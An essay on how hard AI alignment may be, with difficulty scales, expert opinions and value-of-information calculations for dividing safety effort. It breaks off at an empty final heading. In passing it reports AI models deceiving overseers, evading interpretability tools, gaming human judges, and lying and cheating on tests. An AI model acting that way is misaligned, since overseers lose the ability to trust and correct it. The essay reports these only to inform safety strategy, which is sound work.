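# The value of learning how hard AI alignment is before deciding where safety effort goes

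## The question, and what "how hard is alignment" means

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Developers manage this fairly well with today's systems, though far from perfectly. Nobody knows how hard it will be with systems much more capable than people, and informed guesses range from easy to impossible. Alignment difficulty means the amount and kind of work needed to make very capable AI systems reliably act as intended.

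The uncertainty matters because the people, money and computing power available for AI safety are limited and must be divided among several kinds of work. Direct work is research that tries to make AI systems aligned, for instance through better training methods. Governance work deals with laws, standards, company rules and international agreements about AI. Pause advocacy seeks a halt or long delay in the development of more capable AI. Diagnostic work is research to find out how hard alignment is, or whether a given system is aligned. A researcher who spends a year on a training method can't spend that year on a treaty, and may still not know at the end of it which the world needed more.

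If alignment is easy, a long halt to AI development gives up years of benefits for little gain in safety. If it is close to impossible, a better training method may only make a dangerous system look safe. The question is how much safety effort should go into finding out how hard alignment is before committing the rest. The answer depends partly on what "hard" means, and people use the word in different ways.

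### Scenarios and levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the simplest definition. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range of difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

In optimistic scenarios, safety failures have very little chance of causing catastrophe because existing techniques are already largely sufficient. Anthropic has two techniques in mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the highly rated ones. In Constitutional AI, an AI does much of the rating, guided by written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they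 are, or dictate its values.

Each scenario describes a difficulty world, a possible world in which alignment is easy, intermediate or very hard. Anthropic counts learning which world we are in among its top priorities, and warns that a very hard world might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist.

The division is too coarse for intermediate worlds, where Anthropic says safety research is most likely to make a large difference. These range from "medium-easy" worlds, where refining Constitutional AI would achieve a lot, to "medium-hard" ones, where the most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is computing by studying its internals. A research manager who learned only that the world is intermediate would still not know what to fund.

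Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the same range as a line with five landmarks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It had been unsolved for half a century when Olah drew the line.) *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) builds on this by replacing the landmarks with techniques. Each level describes what would be enough to align transformative AI, which is roughly AI powerful enough to change the course of society.

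| Level | Technique that suffices | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training ("alignment by default") | Even superhuman systems do the common-sense version of what their training or instructions imply |
| 2 | RLHF | Diligent human feedback over a wide range of situations takes care of the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too thin a signal, and feedback from AI has to supplement it |
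| 4 | Scalable oversight: using AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone | Models that understand their situation learn to look good to a human judge, but better-than-human judging removes the tendency |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | AIs aligned by the earlier methods must help invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour, so overseers must look inside the model |
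| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Models evade the interpretability tools too, but people can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Misalignment appears too suddenly, or too late, for safe experiments |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Deep learning systems resist alignment whatever their designers change |
| 10 | None | Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

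The scale has two breaks. Above level 3, good behaviour as judged by humans is no longer a sufficient guide to whether a system is aligned, because a capable enough system may have learned to produce whatever its judges like. Above level 7, a sudden gain in capability makes earlier alignment methods obsolete. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this the sharp left turn. Martin placed the techniques used in 2023 between levels 2 and 3.

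The levels are more useful to a funder than the scenarios because each one corresponds to a line of research. But the scale only gives the order of the levels, not the distances between them, and Martin suspects big jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. It also ranks techniques by which problems they solve, which may not match how hard they are to develop. Martin concedes that interpretability could turn out to be much easier than getting scalable oversight to work. Level 6 would then require more powerful methods than level 4, but not more effort for that step.

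### Difficulty measured in years

A different approach is to ask how much longer the safe route takes. The quantity is a ratio, the alignment tax, and its subject is AGI, artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work people can:

alignment tax = (years to build aligned AGI if nobody builds AGI until they are more than 95% confident that it is safe) ÷ (years to build AGI as things stand)

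A tax of 1 means that safety adds no time. If AGI is ten years away as things stand, a tax of 1.2 adds two years and a tax of 2 adds ten. The figures below are rough translations of different camps' public positions, not poll results. Machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem imply a tax of about 1. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which treat the problem as real but tractable, imply something like 1.1 to 1.5. Many researchers at MIRI, which has long been pessimistic about alignment, give substantial probability to a tax of 2 or more, including a real chance of far higher values.

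The ratio usefully expresses difficulty in the unit required for deciding on a pause, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to alignment. Suppose that safe AGI would take 12 years from today. If AGI is otherwise 10 years away, the tax is 1.2. If sudden progress cuts those 10 years to 4 but the safe route still takes 12, the tax rises to 3. Alignment would then look very hard instead of tractable, even though alignment techniques had become no harder to find. Faster AI might also speed up safety research, which would reduce this effect. The ratio also includes the time it takes to check for safety, because the safe route ends only when people are confident, so a technique that works but that nobody can verify still produces a high tax.

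Difficulty can also be measured by effort. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) converts Olah's landmarks into person-years, largely by asking language models for rough estimates. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, much of it the work of boiler inspectors. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Work on AI safety since 2001 comes to between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle value near 10,000. Work on P versus NP comes to only 3,000 to 6,000, less than steam-engine safety, although the problem sits much further along Olah's line. Beyond Apollo, a problem's place on the line reflects how much it depends on a new idea that money and staff cannot be relied on to produce, rather than how much work it takes. A definition of alignment difficulty therefore has to include the kind of work as well as the quantity.

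The essay concludes that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety, probably easier than the Apollo program, and perhaps 10 to 20% done. If progress is proportional to effort, the whole job would take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is large but feasible, though these totals are too rough to rely on. The essay also concludes that the field will very likely not finish before superintelligence arrives. The two conclusions are consistent, and they show why "how hard?" and "how hard in the time we have?" need separate answers. More funding or a pause could change the second answer without changing the first.

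### Aligned well enough for what?

All of these measures depend on which system people need to align. Martin distinguishes two standards. Under the stricter one, a technique must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. Under the looser one, it only has to align systems powerful enough to reduce the danger from other AI, for example by strengthening cyberdefence or doing alignment research.

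Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, builds a strategy on the looser standard in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He grants that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult. On this view, humans have the much smaller job of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and then letting it work on superintelligence. Someone who holds this position can call alignment tractable while agreeing with a pessimist about how hard superintelligence is to align. They would then disagree about whether the handover works, and an estimate of "alignment difficulty" would hide that disagreement unless it specified which system it was for.

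*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to Martin's scale, treats difficulty as depending on the AI's architecture, the difficulty of the "high impact tasks" it must perform to reduce overall risk, and the complexity of the feedback needed to get it to perform them as intended. Architecture matters because a method such as Constitutional AI might suffice for a plain language model but fail for an equally capable agent that learned mostly by trial and error. Since developers choose the architecture, they partly determine how difficult alignment is.

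Stephen McAleese, who has written on the size of the AI safety field, suggested plotting task difficulty and feedback complexity on separate axes. The follow-up keeps them on one axis because views about them tend to go together. People who expect alignment to need very complex feedback also expect other developers to release more dangerous systems, so they think more drastic tasks are necessary. This is a fair description of how opinions cluster, but it seems a weak reason for merging the axes, at least for deciding where effort should go. Evidence that simple feedback is enough for today's research assistants is relevant to feedback complexity but may be irrelevant to task difficulty, and a single scale would count it as good news about both.

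None of these definitions measures the total risk from AI. Martin's scale covers only technical difficulty. A company could know exactly how to align its system and skip the work because a competitor was close behind, and people could misuse a perfectly aligned system.

### The case for finding out first

Most alignment research asks how to align AI systems. There is an argument that, in the short term, asking how hard the task is may matter more. It consists of five claims:

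1. Uncertainty about alignment difficulty is large, and much of it is Knightian, meaning that nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities.
2. Reducing this uncertainty may be much easier than solving alignment, even in worlds where alignment is hard.
3. Research that aims at the question directly may look different from most existing research, which bears on it only as a by-product.
4. An answer would change strategy, by showing what humanity should do and by giving companies and governments evidence they could all recognise.
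5. The question is therefore among the most important research directions now, above all because a very hard world with little time left calls for discovering that fact and convincing others of it.

The argument depends most on claim 2. If learning how hard alignment is were as hard as solving it, there would be little reason to learn that first. The argument also depends on claim 4, because an answer that changed nobody's plans would have no practical use. Claim 1 is the easiest to check against what people in the field have said since.

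### Where informed people stand

There is considerable agreement about present systems. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Leike, Hubinger's colleague at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he was more optimistic than ever and that alignment increasingly looks solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes.

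People draw different conclusions from this shared starting point. Hubinger thinks it very possible that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem, and he thinks the evidence so far has done little to rule this out. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than expected, but also that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had by then left an AI safety job, believing that current strategies will be enough.

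Estimates of the risk from AI also vary. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Greenblatt thinks that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. These figures are not directly comparable, because they concern different outcomes and rest on different assumptions about how hard people try. None of them is an estimate of how hard alignment is.

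Later statements have not resolved the disagreement. In an August 2026 debate (full transcript in gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute and now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states the institute's view that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. In November 2026, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice. He wrote that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

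Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is harder to classify. According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will find the solution themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but would not come without regulation. By October 2026, The Information had attributed a more pessimistic view to him in the headline of *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

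These views come from prominent people, several of whom work for companies that build the systems in question, and they are not a survey. But they support claim 1, at least on the size of the uncertainty. They also suggest what the uncertainty is about. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports on a November 2026 debate between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. One important point at issue was how well people should expect far more powerful AIs to treat them, and how much it matters for that question that current AIs mostly seem nice.

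## How the value of information is calculated

The value of settling the disagreement about how hard alignment is depends on what people would then do differently. The standard measure in decision theory is the value of information, which is the expected outcome of choosing after seeing the evidence minus the expected outcome of choosing before seeing it.

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. The standard formulas come from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard illustrated the idea by working out how much a construction company bidding for a government contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before making its own.

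### The formulas

A funder has to pick an action *a* without knowing which world *w* is the true one. Write p(w) for the probability that the funder gives to each world, and u(a, w) for how good the outcome is if the funder picks *a* and the world turns out to be *w*. A funder who chooses now can expect:

value of choosing now = max over a of [ Σ over w of p(w) × u(a, w) ]

In words, take each action, average its outcomes over the worlds according to their probabilities, and pick the action with the best average. Perfect information reverses the order of the two steps:

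value of choosing with perfect information = Σ over w of [ p(w) × max over a of u(a, w) ]

With perfect information, the funder picks the best action in each world. The formula still averages over the worlds, because the funder doesn't know in advance which world the evidence will reveal. The value of perfect information is this average minus the expected value of the best single action chosen without the evidence.

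Real evidence is imperfect. It comes as a signal *s*, such as a test result, that is more probable in some worlds than in others. After seeing it the funder revises each world's probability by Bayes's theorem, p(w | s) = p(s | w) × p(w) ÷ p(s), and then chooses:

value of choosing after a signal = Σ over s of p(s) × { max over a of [ Σ over w of p(w | s) × u(a, w) ] }

The value of a signal is the expected value of choosing after seeing it, minus the expected value of choosing now. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) states the same definitions in terms of losses instead of gains, and notes that a signal can never be worth more than perfect information. This is because a funder who knows how hard alignment is can do at least as well as one who has only a hint.

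*Using social values in the prioritization of research* reports that ecologists have used the perfect-information formula to find the point at which they should stop monitoring and act. Their problem is similar to the question about alignment, although ecologists usually have better numbers.

### Three worlds and three strategies

The numbers in this example illustrate the method and are not estimates. The funder gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the easy, intermediate and very hard worlds, and can put most of its effort into one of three strategies. The entries are chances of a good outcome.

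| World (probability) | Mostly technical research | Mostly governance of misuse and social effects | Mostly pause advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.3) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Intermediate (0.5) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Very hard (0.2) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average before any evidence | 0.640 | 0.548 | 0.635 |

The averages in the bottom row come from the first formula. For technical research, the sum is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.640. This is the highest average, though only half a percentage point above pause advocacy, so technical research is the best choice without evidence.

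A funder who knew which world they were in would choose governance in the easy world, technical research in the intermediate world and pause advocacy in the very hard world. The expected chance of a good outcome would then be 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.718. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.718 − 0.640 = 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points. If these numbers were right, no diagnostic work on the question could be worth more than 7.8 points to this funder.

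Most of the 7.8 points come from the very hard world, where the funder gains 30 points by switching from research to a pause. That world has a probability of 0.2, so it contributes 6 points. The easy world contributes only 1.8, because governance is only slightly better there than the research the funder would have done anyway. The intermediate world is the most probable but contributes nothing, because a funder who learns for certain that the world is intermediate keeps funding research.

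### An imperfect alarm

The next example replaces perfect information with an alarm, which stands for any warning sign that is more common in very hard worlds. The alarm sounds in 60% of very hard worlds and 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 6, meaning it is six times as likely to sound in a very hard world as in any other.

The probability that the world is very hard and the alarm sounds is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability that the world is one of the other two and the alarm sounds is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The total probability of an alarm is therefore 0.20, so an alarm raises the probability of the very hard world from 0.2 to 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. The probability of the easy world falls to 0.15 and that of the intermediate world to 0.25.

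With those probabilities, technical research has a 0.37 chance of a good outcome and pause advocacy has 0.5175, so the funder should switch to pause advocacy. If the alarm does not go off, the probability of the very hard world drops to 0.1 and technical research remains best, at 0.7075. The overall chance of a good outcome with the alarm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5175 + 0.8 × 0.7075 = 0.6695. Without the alarm it is 0.640, so the alarm is worth 2.95 percentage points.

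A funder who hears the alarm expects a worse future, 0.5175 instead of 0.640, but the alarm did no harm. Tomasik (2007) warns in *Expected value of information* that the casual definition, the change in expected value before and after learning, can mislead, as it does here. The alarm should be judged against what the funder would have done in the same circumstances without it, which is to continue with technical research and have a 0.37 chance. The alarm therefore adds 14.75 percentage points in the one case in five when it sounds, which again gives an average gain of 2.95 points.

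### When evidence is worth little

Information has no value if it doesn't change any action, even if it greatly improves a forecast. *Revelation Control* (2026) states the general rule that finer information has value exactly when no policy based on the coarser information would already be optimal. A funder with only these three strategies could gain nothing from a very detailed picture of how an AI system works, but a lot from one crude fact about it.

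Whether a signal changes a funder's action depends on what the funder believed beforehand. In the example, technical research and pause advocacy are equally good when the very hard world has a probability of about 21%, if the easy and intermediate worlds keep their relative odds of three to five. An optimist who starts below about 4% will stay under that threshold even after an alarm, and a pessimist who starts above about 38% will stay over it even after no alarm, so the alarm is worth nothing to either of them. This is true even if they agree about how reliable the alarm is and revise their beliefs a lot. Someone who starts at 3% and hears the alarm should move to about 16% and still continue with technical research.

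Opinions in the field vary widely, so the same diagnostic work may be valuable to people who are unsure how hard alignment is and worthless to those who are confident either way, who would need stronger evidence to change their decisions. The calculation also doesn't show whose starting probabilities are right.

Because the options in the example are nearly tied, weak evidence is enough to change the choice. A much worse alarm might sound in 12% of very hard worlds and 10% of the others. Hearing it raises the probability of the very hard world only from 20% to about 23%, but that crosses the threshold, so the funder should switch from research to pause advocacy. Even though the alarm can reverse the strategy, having it is worth only 0.07 percentage points, so the funder would lose little without it.

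Evidence can still be valuable when two strategies are nearly tied. The original alarm is worth most, about 3.2 points, to someone who starts exactly at the tie. The value of evidence depends on how far the strategies differ within each world. Research and a pause have almost the same average, but a pause is 30 points better in the very hard world and 10 points worse in the intermediate one. If research were instead half a point better in every world, the averages would be just as close, but no evidence could help anyone choose between them.

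The value of evidence also depends on what other evidence the funder has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of a signal as the value of having it and the existing information together, minus the value of the existing information alone. Suppose the funder in the example already has the alarm and considers building a second one with the same error rates. The second adds about 0.86 points if the two err independently, less than a third of what the first was worth, and nothing if it merely copies the first. Signals can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, for instance when neither alone is strong enough to change the decision.

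### Good's theorem

The value of information was not negative in any of these calculations, and a short 1967 proof by the British statistician I. J. Good explains why. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) summarises the result as showing that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence instead of ignoring it.

A funder who chooses before seeing the evidence must pick one action for all possible results. A funder who looks first can pick a different action for each result, or the same one every time, so looking first can't lower the best achievable average. Mathematically, a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rules for the United States. If it can choose the best rules for each state separately, total income can't end up lower than under the best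 single set of rules for the whole country.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is zero only if every result would lead to the same best action, or if the decision-maker already knows the result. Otherwise it is positive. The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms found a version in unpublished notes from the 1920s by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and Torsell points to another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

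The theorem guarantees a better result only on average. In the example, there is an 8% chance that the alarm sounds even though the world is not very hard. The funder then switches to pause advocacy and does about 8 points worse than if it had continued with research. By the theorem, the funder should still accept this risk because the correct alarms more than make up for it.

The theorem applies only to free information. Ahmed and Salow explain that "free" excludes every cost, including time and lost opportunities as well as money. Diagnostic work on alignment is rarely free in this sense, since it uses researchers who could have done direct work. The evidence must also arrive while there is still a chance to act on it. The theorem therefore shows only that a funder should look at results that cost nothing to look at, and doesn't settle how much to spend on producing them.

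The investigation must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked at the crucial moment whether it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. A test of AI safety that required building a dangerous system could go wrong in the same way. Good's proof also covers only one decision-maker, so it gives no guarantee when other developers or governments can react to what the funder learns.

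### Reading the evidence correctly

Good also assumed that people correctly use Bayes's theorem to revise their beliefs, then choose the best action given those beliefs, and that they are certain in advance that they will do so. Amin and colleagues note that a signal's value can't be negative if people use it optimally, since they can always ignore it. They also show that its value can be negative if people misread it.

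They study correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. A doctor may count a test result once directly and again through an AI recommendation that already took it into account. The same mistake is easy to make with news about AI. Suppose an optimistic funder gives the very hard world a 3% chance and hears about one alarm from two newspapers. If the funder counts the alarm once, that probability rises to about 16%, and the funder should stay with technical research. Counting it twice raises the probability to about 53%, and the funder switches to pause advocacy. With the numbers in the table, a funder who always makes this mistake does about a quarter of a point worse on average than one who never hears about the alarm.

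Xu gives an example from driving. A lorry in the next lane may brake because a car hidden behind it is cutting in. A driver who doesn't notice the lorry braking stays in lane, which is safe, and so does a driver who notices and understands why. But a driver who notices without considering that a hidden car may be cutting in may take the chance to change lanes and cause a crash. With Xu's numbers, this driver is worse off on average than one who noticed nothing.

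An organisation that expects to misread a certain kind of evidence, or to panic on seeing it, can have a sound reason not to look at it. It could often do better by deciding beforehand what each result would mean and how it would respond. Ahmed and Salow reach a related conclusion on more theoretical grounds. They hold that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering evidence before acting is rational only when it is a way to do this.

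The main counterexample is an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. An observer can judge the hand's position only to within one place on either side. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. Looking therefore leads the observer to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even, and lose. The same happens at every odd position, and at every even position the observer makes the opposite bet and loses.

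One objection is that the observer could work out what is going on from the pattern. Ahmed and Salow reply that the observer would need to know exactly which evidence came in, and a blurred glimpse doesn't reveal that. Even if they are right, the problem need not affect an alarm that clearly either sounds or stays silent. It matters more when the evidence is a vague impression of how a system behaves.

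Another exception depends on the theory of rational choice. Good used the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person weighs the possible states of the world by how probable they are. Skyrms explains that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Someone who follows that theory may turn down a free look because it would lead to an act that is bad news, even though the act causes no harm. Wheeler reports the traditional Bayesian answer that supposed exceptions involve a hidden downside of learning, which should be included in the calculation. This seems right for delay and for lit matches, but it is less convincing for the clock, where looking has no downside of its own and the damage comes from what the observer concludes.

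### Decision value and entropy reduction

Researchers also use "value of information" for a different quantity, the expected fall in uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w), measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one world is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the three-world example, entropy starts at 1.49 bits.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) uses this definition to test how well language models can find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's belief about a larger question. In one of its examples, the larger question is whether the United States will have a recession, and the crux is whether investment in AI data centres will level off within six months. Entropy reduction is a sensible measure for a forecaster, who wants accurate beliefs about the recession. But the formula contains only probabilities,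 not actions or outcomes, so it can't distinguish a discovery that would redirect the whole field from one that would only make people more certain.

The difference is large even in the simple example. The table compares the alarm with true answers to several questions about the world.

| Evidence | Expected fall in entropy (bits) | Decision value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three worlds is it? | 1.49 | 7.8 |
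| Is it intermediate, yes or no? | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| Is it easy, yes or no? | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| Is it very hard, yes or no? | 0.72 | 6.0 |
| The alarm | 0.15 | 2.95 |

The yes-or-no question that removes the least uncertainty is worth the most. It asks whether alignment is very hard, which is the case in which the funder's default plan fails badly. Asking whether alignment is easy removes more uncertainty but is worth less than half as much. If the answer is yes, governance is 6 points better than research, and if it is no, pause advocacy is less than 1.5 points better than research. The unreliable alarm removes about a sixth as much uncertainty as asking whether alignment is easy, but it is worth slightly more.

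The two measures coincide for one kind of decision. Suppose the action is to announce a probability for each world, and the penalty is the logarithm of one over the probability given to the true world. Kamatsuka and Yoshida show that the value of a signal to such a forecaster is exactly the expected fall in entropy. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) generalise the point by calling a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in some decision problem. Entropy reduction is valid in this sense, but that doesn't make it the right measure for a different decision.

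Entropy reduction has some support as a general-purpose measure when nobody knows which decisions the evidence will serve. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) consider investors who fear ruin and who face investments that offer no riskless profit. For a given set of starting beliefs, entropy reduction ranks sources of information for all such investors, whatever their wealth or other preferences. A safety funder, by contrast, is choosing among a few large strategies. Whether to pay for a test of whether alignment is easy or a test of whether it is very hard depends on how much the funder would gain in each case by switching strategies, and a forecast of how far beliefs will move doesn't measure that gain.

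## What knowing the difficulty would change

The worked example assumed that a different strategy is best at each level of difficulty. Anthropic and Martin also think this, and they largely agree on which strategy suits each level.

### If alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, Anthropic expects the main dangers to be misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in international power, and says it may turn towards helping policymakers with such problems. Martin argues for the same shift on the grounds that once people have an aligned and very powerful AI, the risk of misuse doesn't depend on how hard the AI was to align. The easier alignment is, the larger the share of the total risk that comes from misuse, so more effort should go to preventing misuse and to economic and geopolitical problems. This also assumes that work on misuse reduces it, but misuse could be the largest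 remaining risk and still be hard to reduce.

Some technical work would remain. Martin expects that, towards the harder end of the easy range, systems would honestly pursue crude targets, such as raising a company's stock price, and thinks dealing with them would take both research and governance.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job in December 2025, has already made this switch. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models learn what is good and bad from the human text they train on, that further training easily pushes them towards the good, and that today's tools will probably be enough. Garriga-Alonso suggests working instead on problems such as bioterrorism, stopping anyone from gaining permanent power over everyone else, economic incentives that destroy what people value, and the welfare of animals and digital minds. These problems have little in common,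 so learning that alignment is easy would free up effort but wouldn't settle where it should go.

### If alignment is neither easy nor very hard

Anthropic sees its main contribution in an intermediate world as identifying the risks and finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. Martin adds that governance should give the leading projects enough time to use these methods. Governance work would therefore have a different aim than in an easy world, and might need different people and laws.

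The choice of research also depends on how hard alignment is. Hubinger thinks developers can manage if they only have to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He is worried about systems whose behaviour people can no longer judge. For those he recommends interpretability and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to practise detecting and fixing the problem. He also wants training methods reliable enough to work the first time, without people checking the results and trying again.

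Leike hopes to hand much of this work to AI. Hubinger agrees that this is a very good plan, but thinks people still need to work on the hard problems now. They may have to solve some of those problems to align the AI that does the research, and a race could leave too little time to do everything at the end.

### If alignment is very hard

Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so that they can stop dangerous AI from being built. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the collective effort might instead go into safety research, with AI progress halted in the meantime. Martin would apply thorough testing and interpretability to the most advanced systems, to show that the pessimists are right and build support for stopping.

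A stronger claim in the case for finding out first is that if people knew alignment was out of reach for about 50 years, a long-term halt would be the only option left, however hard to coordinate. They could then attempt measures that are too risky while the difficulty is uncertain, and stop using political capital on measures that merely delay AI.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which Martin co-wrote, helps explain why certainty would make such measures less risky. It warns that a failed moratorium may be much worse than none, because a partial slowdown could hold back the most cautious developers most. They would then lose the lead they need to build defences against dangerous AI. But if nobody can align the systems, it hardly matters who builds them first, so that lead isn't valuable and a failed moratorium loses little.

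The earlier example can show the size of this effect. It gave pause advocacy a 0.60 chance of a good outcome in the intermediate world and 0.40 in the very hard one. Suppose that those figures assume advocacy succeeds half the time, and break down as follows:

| World | Technical research | Advocacy succeeds | Advocacy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

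A failed attempt at a halt does 25 percentage points worse than research in the intermediate world and no worse in the very hard one. A funder who has ruled out the easy world should choose advocacy if the very hard world has a probability above 25%. If advocacy succeeds only one time in four, that threshold rises to about 54%. The less likely advocacy is to succeed, the more confident a funder must be that alignment is very hard before choosing it.

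Knowing the difficulty would not make a halt achievable. *We're not ready* accepts that the world is unprepared for catastrophically dangerous models, but warns that advocating a pause now might lead to a partial one, in which some countries stop and others continue. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that work would move to places outside the pause, and that AI would advance faster once the limits were lifted. A critic replied that nobody proposes stopping temporarily and then removing all limits, and that the objection about work moving elsewhere assumes international arms control must fail. Proof that alignment is very hard might help bring countries together, but this dispute is mostly about politics and enforcement.

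### How much time is left

The best strategy for governments also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three approaches. In cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, whose AI systems help protect everyone else. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies effectively nationalises its AI laboratories and races to get ahead. The third is a global moratorium. The table shows which approach the analysis favours.

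| Time until transformative AI | Easy (levels 1–3) | Moderate (levels 4–7) | Very hard (levels 8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with more sophisticated rules, or strategic advantage at some levels | Moratorium |
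| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If AI is more than 20 years away, a government would choose the same approach however hard it learned alignment was, although researchers might still change what they worked on. If AI is closer, knowing the difficulty could determine whether the government races to build it or stops.

The table assumes that the government knows how hard alignment is and is otherwise indifferent between the three approaches. If the government is unsure, it should usually give a moratorium more weight than it would based on the column for the most probable difficulty alone, because misaligned AI could do far more damage than a delay. The harm from a failed moratorium is a reason to limit this extra weight.

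### Where Anthropic places itself

When Anthropic published its three scenarios in 2023, it gave no official probabilities, though views within the company averaged out to a fairly even spread across them. It said it should always act as if it may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not define "sufficient".

Anthropic's researchers have since leaned towards different parts of the intermediate range. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that his view was still close to the one Olah had labelled "Anthropic" on the original chart. He was somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could come close. Leike had been "pretty nervous" earlier in 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and error lied and cheated on tests. By January 2026 he thought simple interventions had proved very effective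 at correcting such behaviour.

These are the two men's own views rather than the company's, and they have not led to very different plans. Both want to continue direct work and automate as much of it as they can. Amodei's statement that safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, matters more for strategy. It seems to shift the burden of proof. In 2023 the company needed evidence to set the pessimistic scenario aside, whereas Amodei's condition for stopping is a belief that safe AI is impossible, so a developer that remained unsure could keep building.

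### Actions that suit every world

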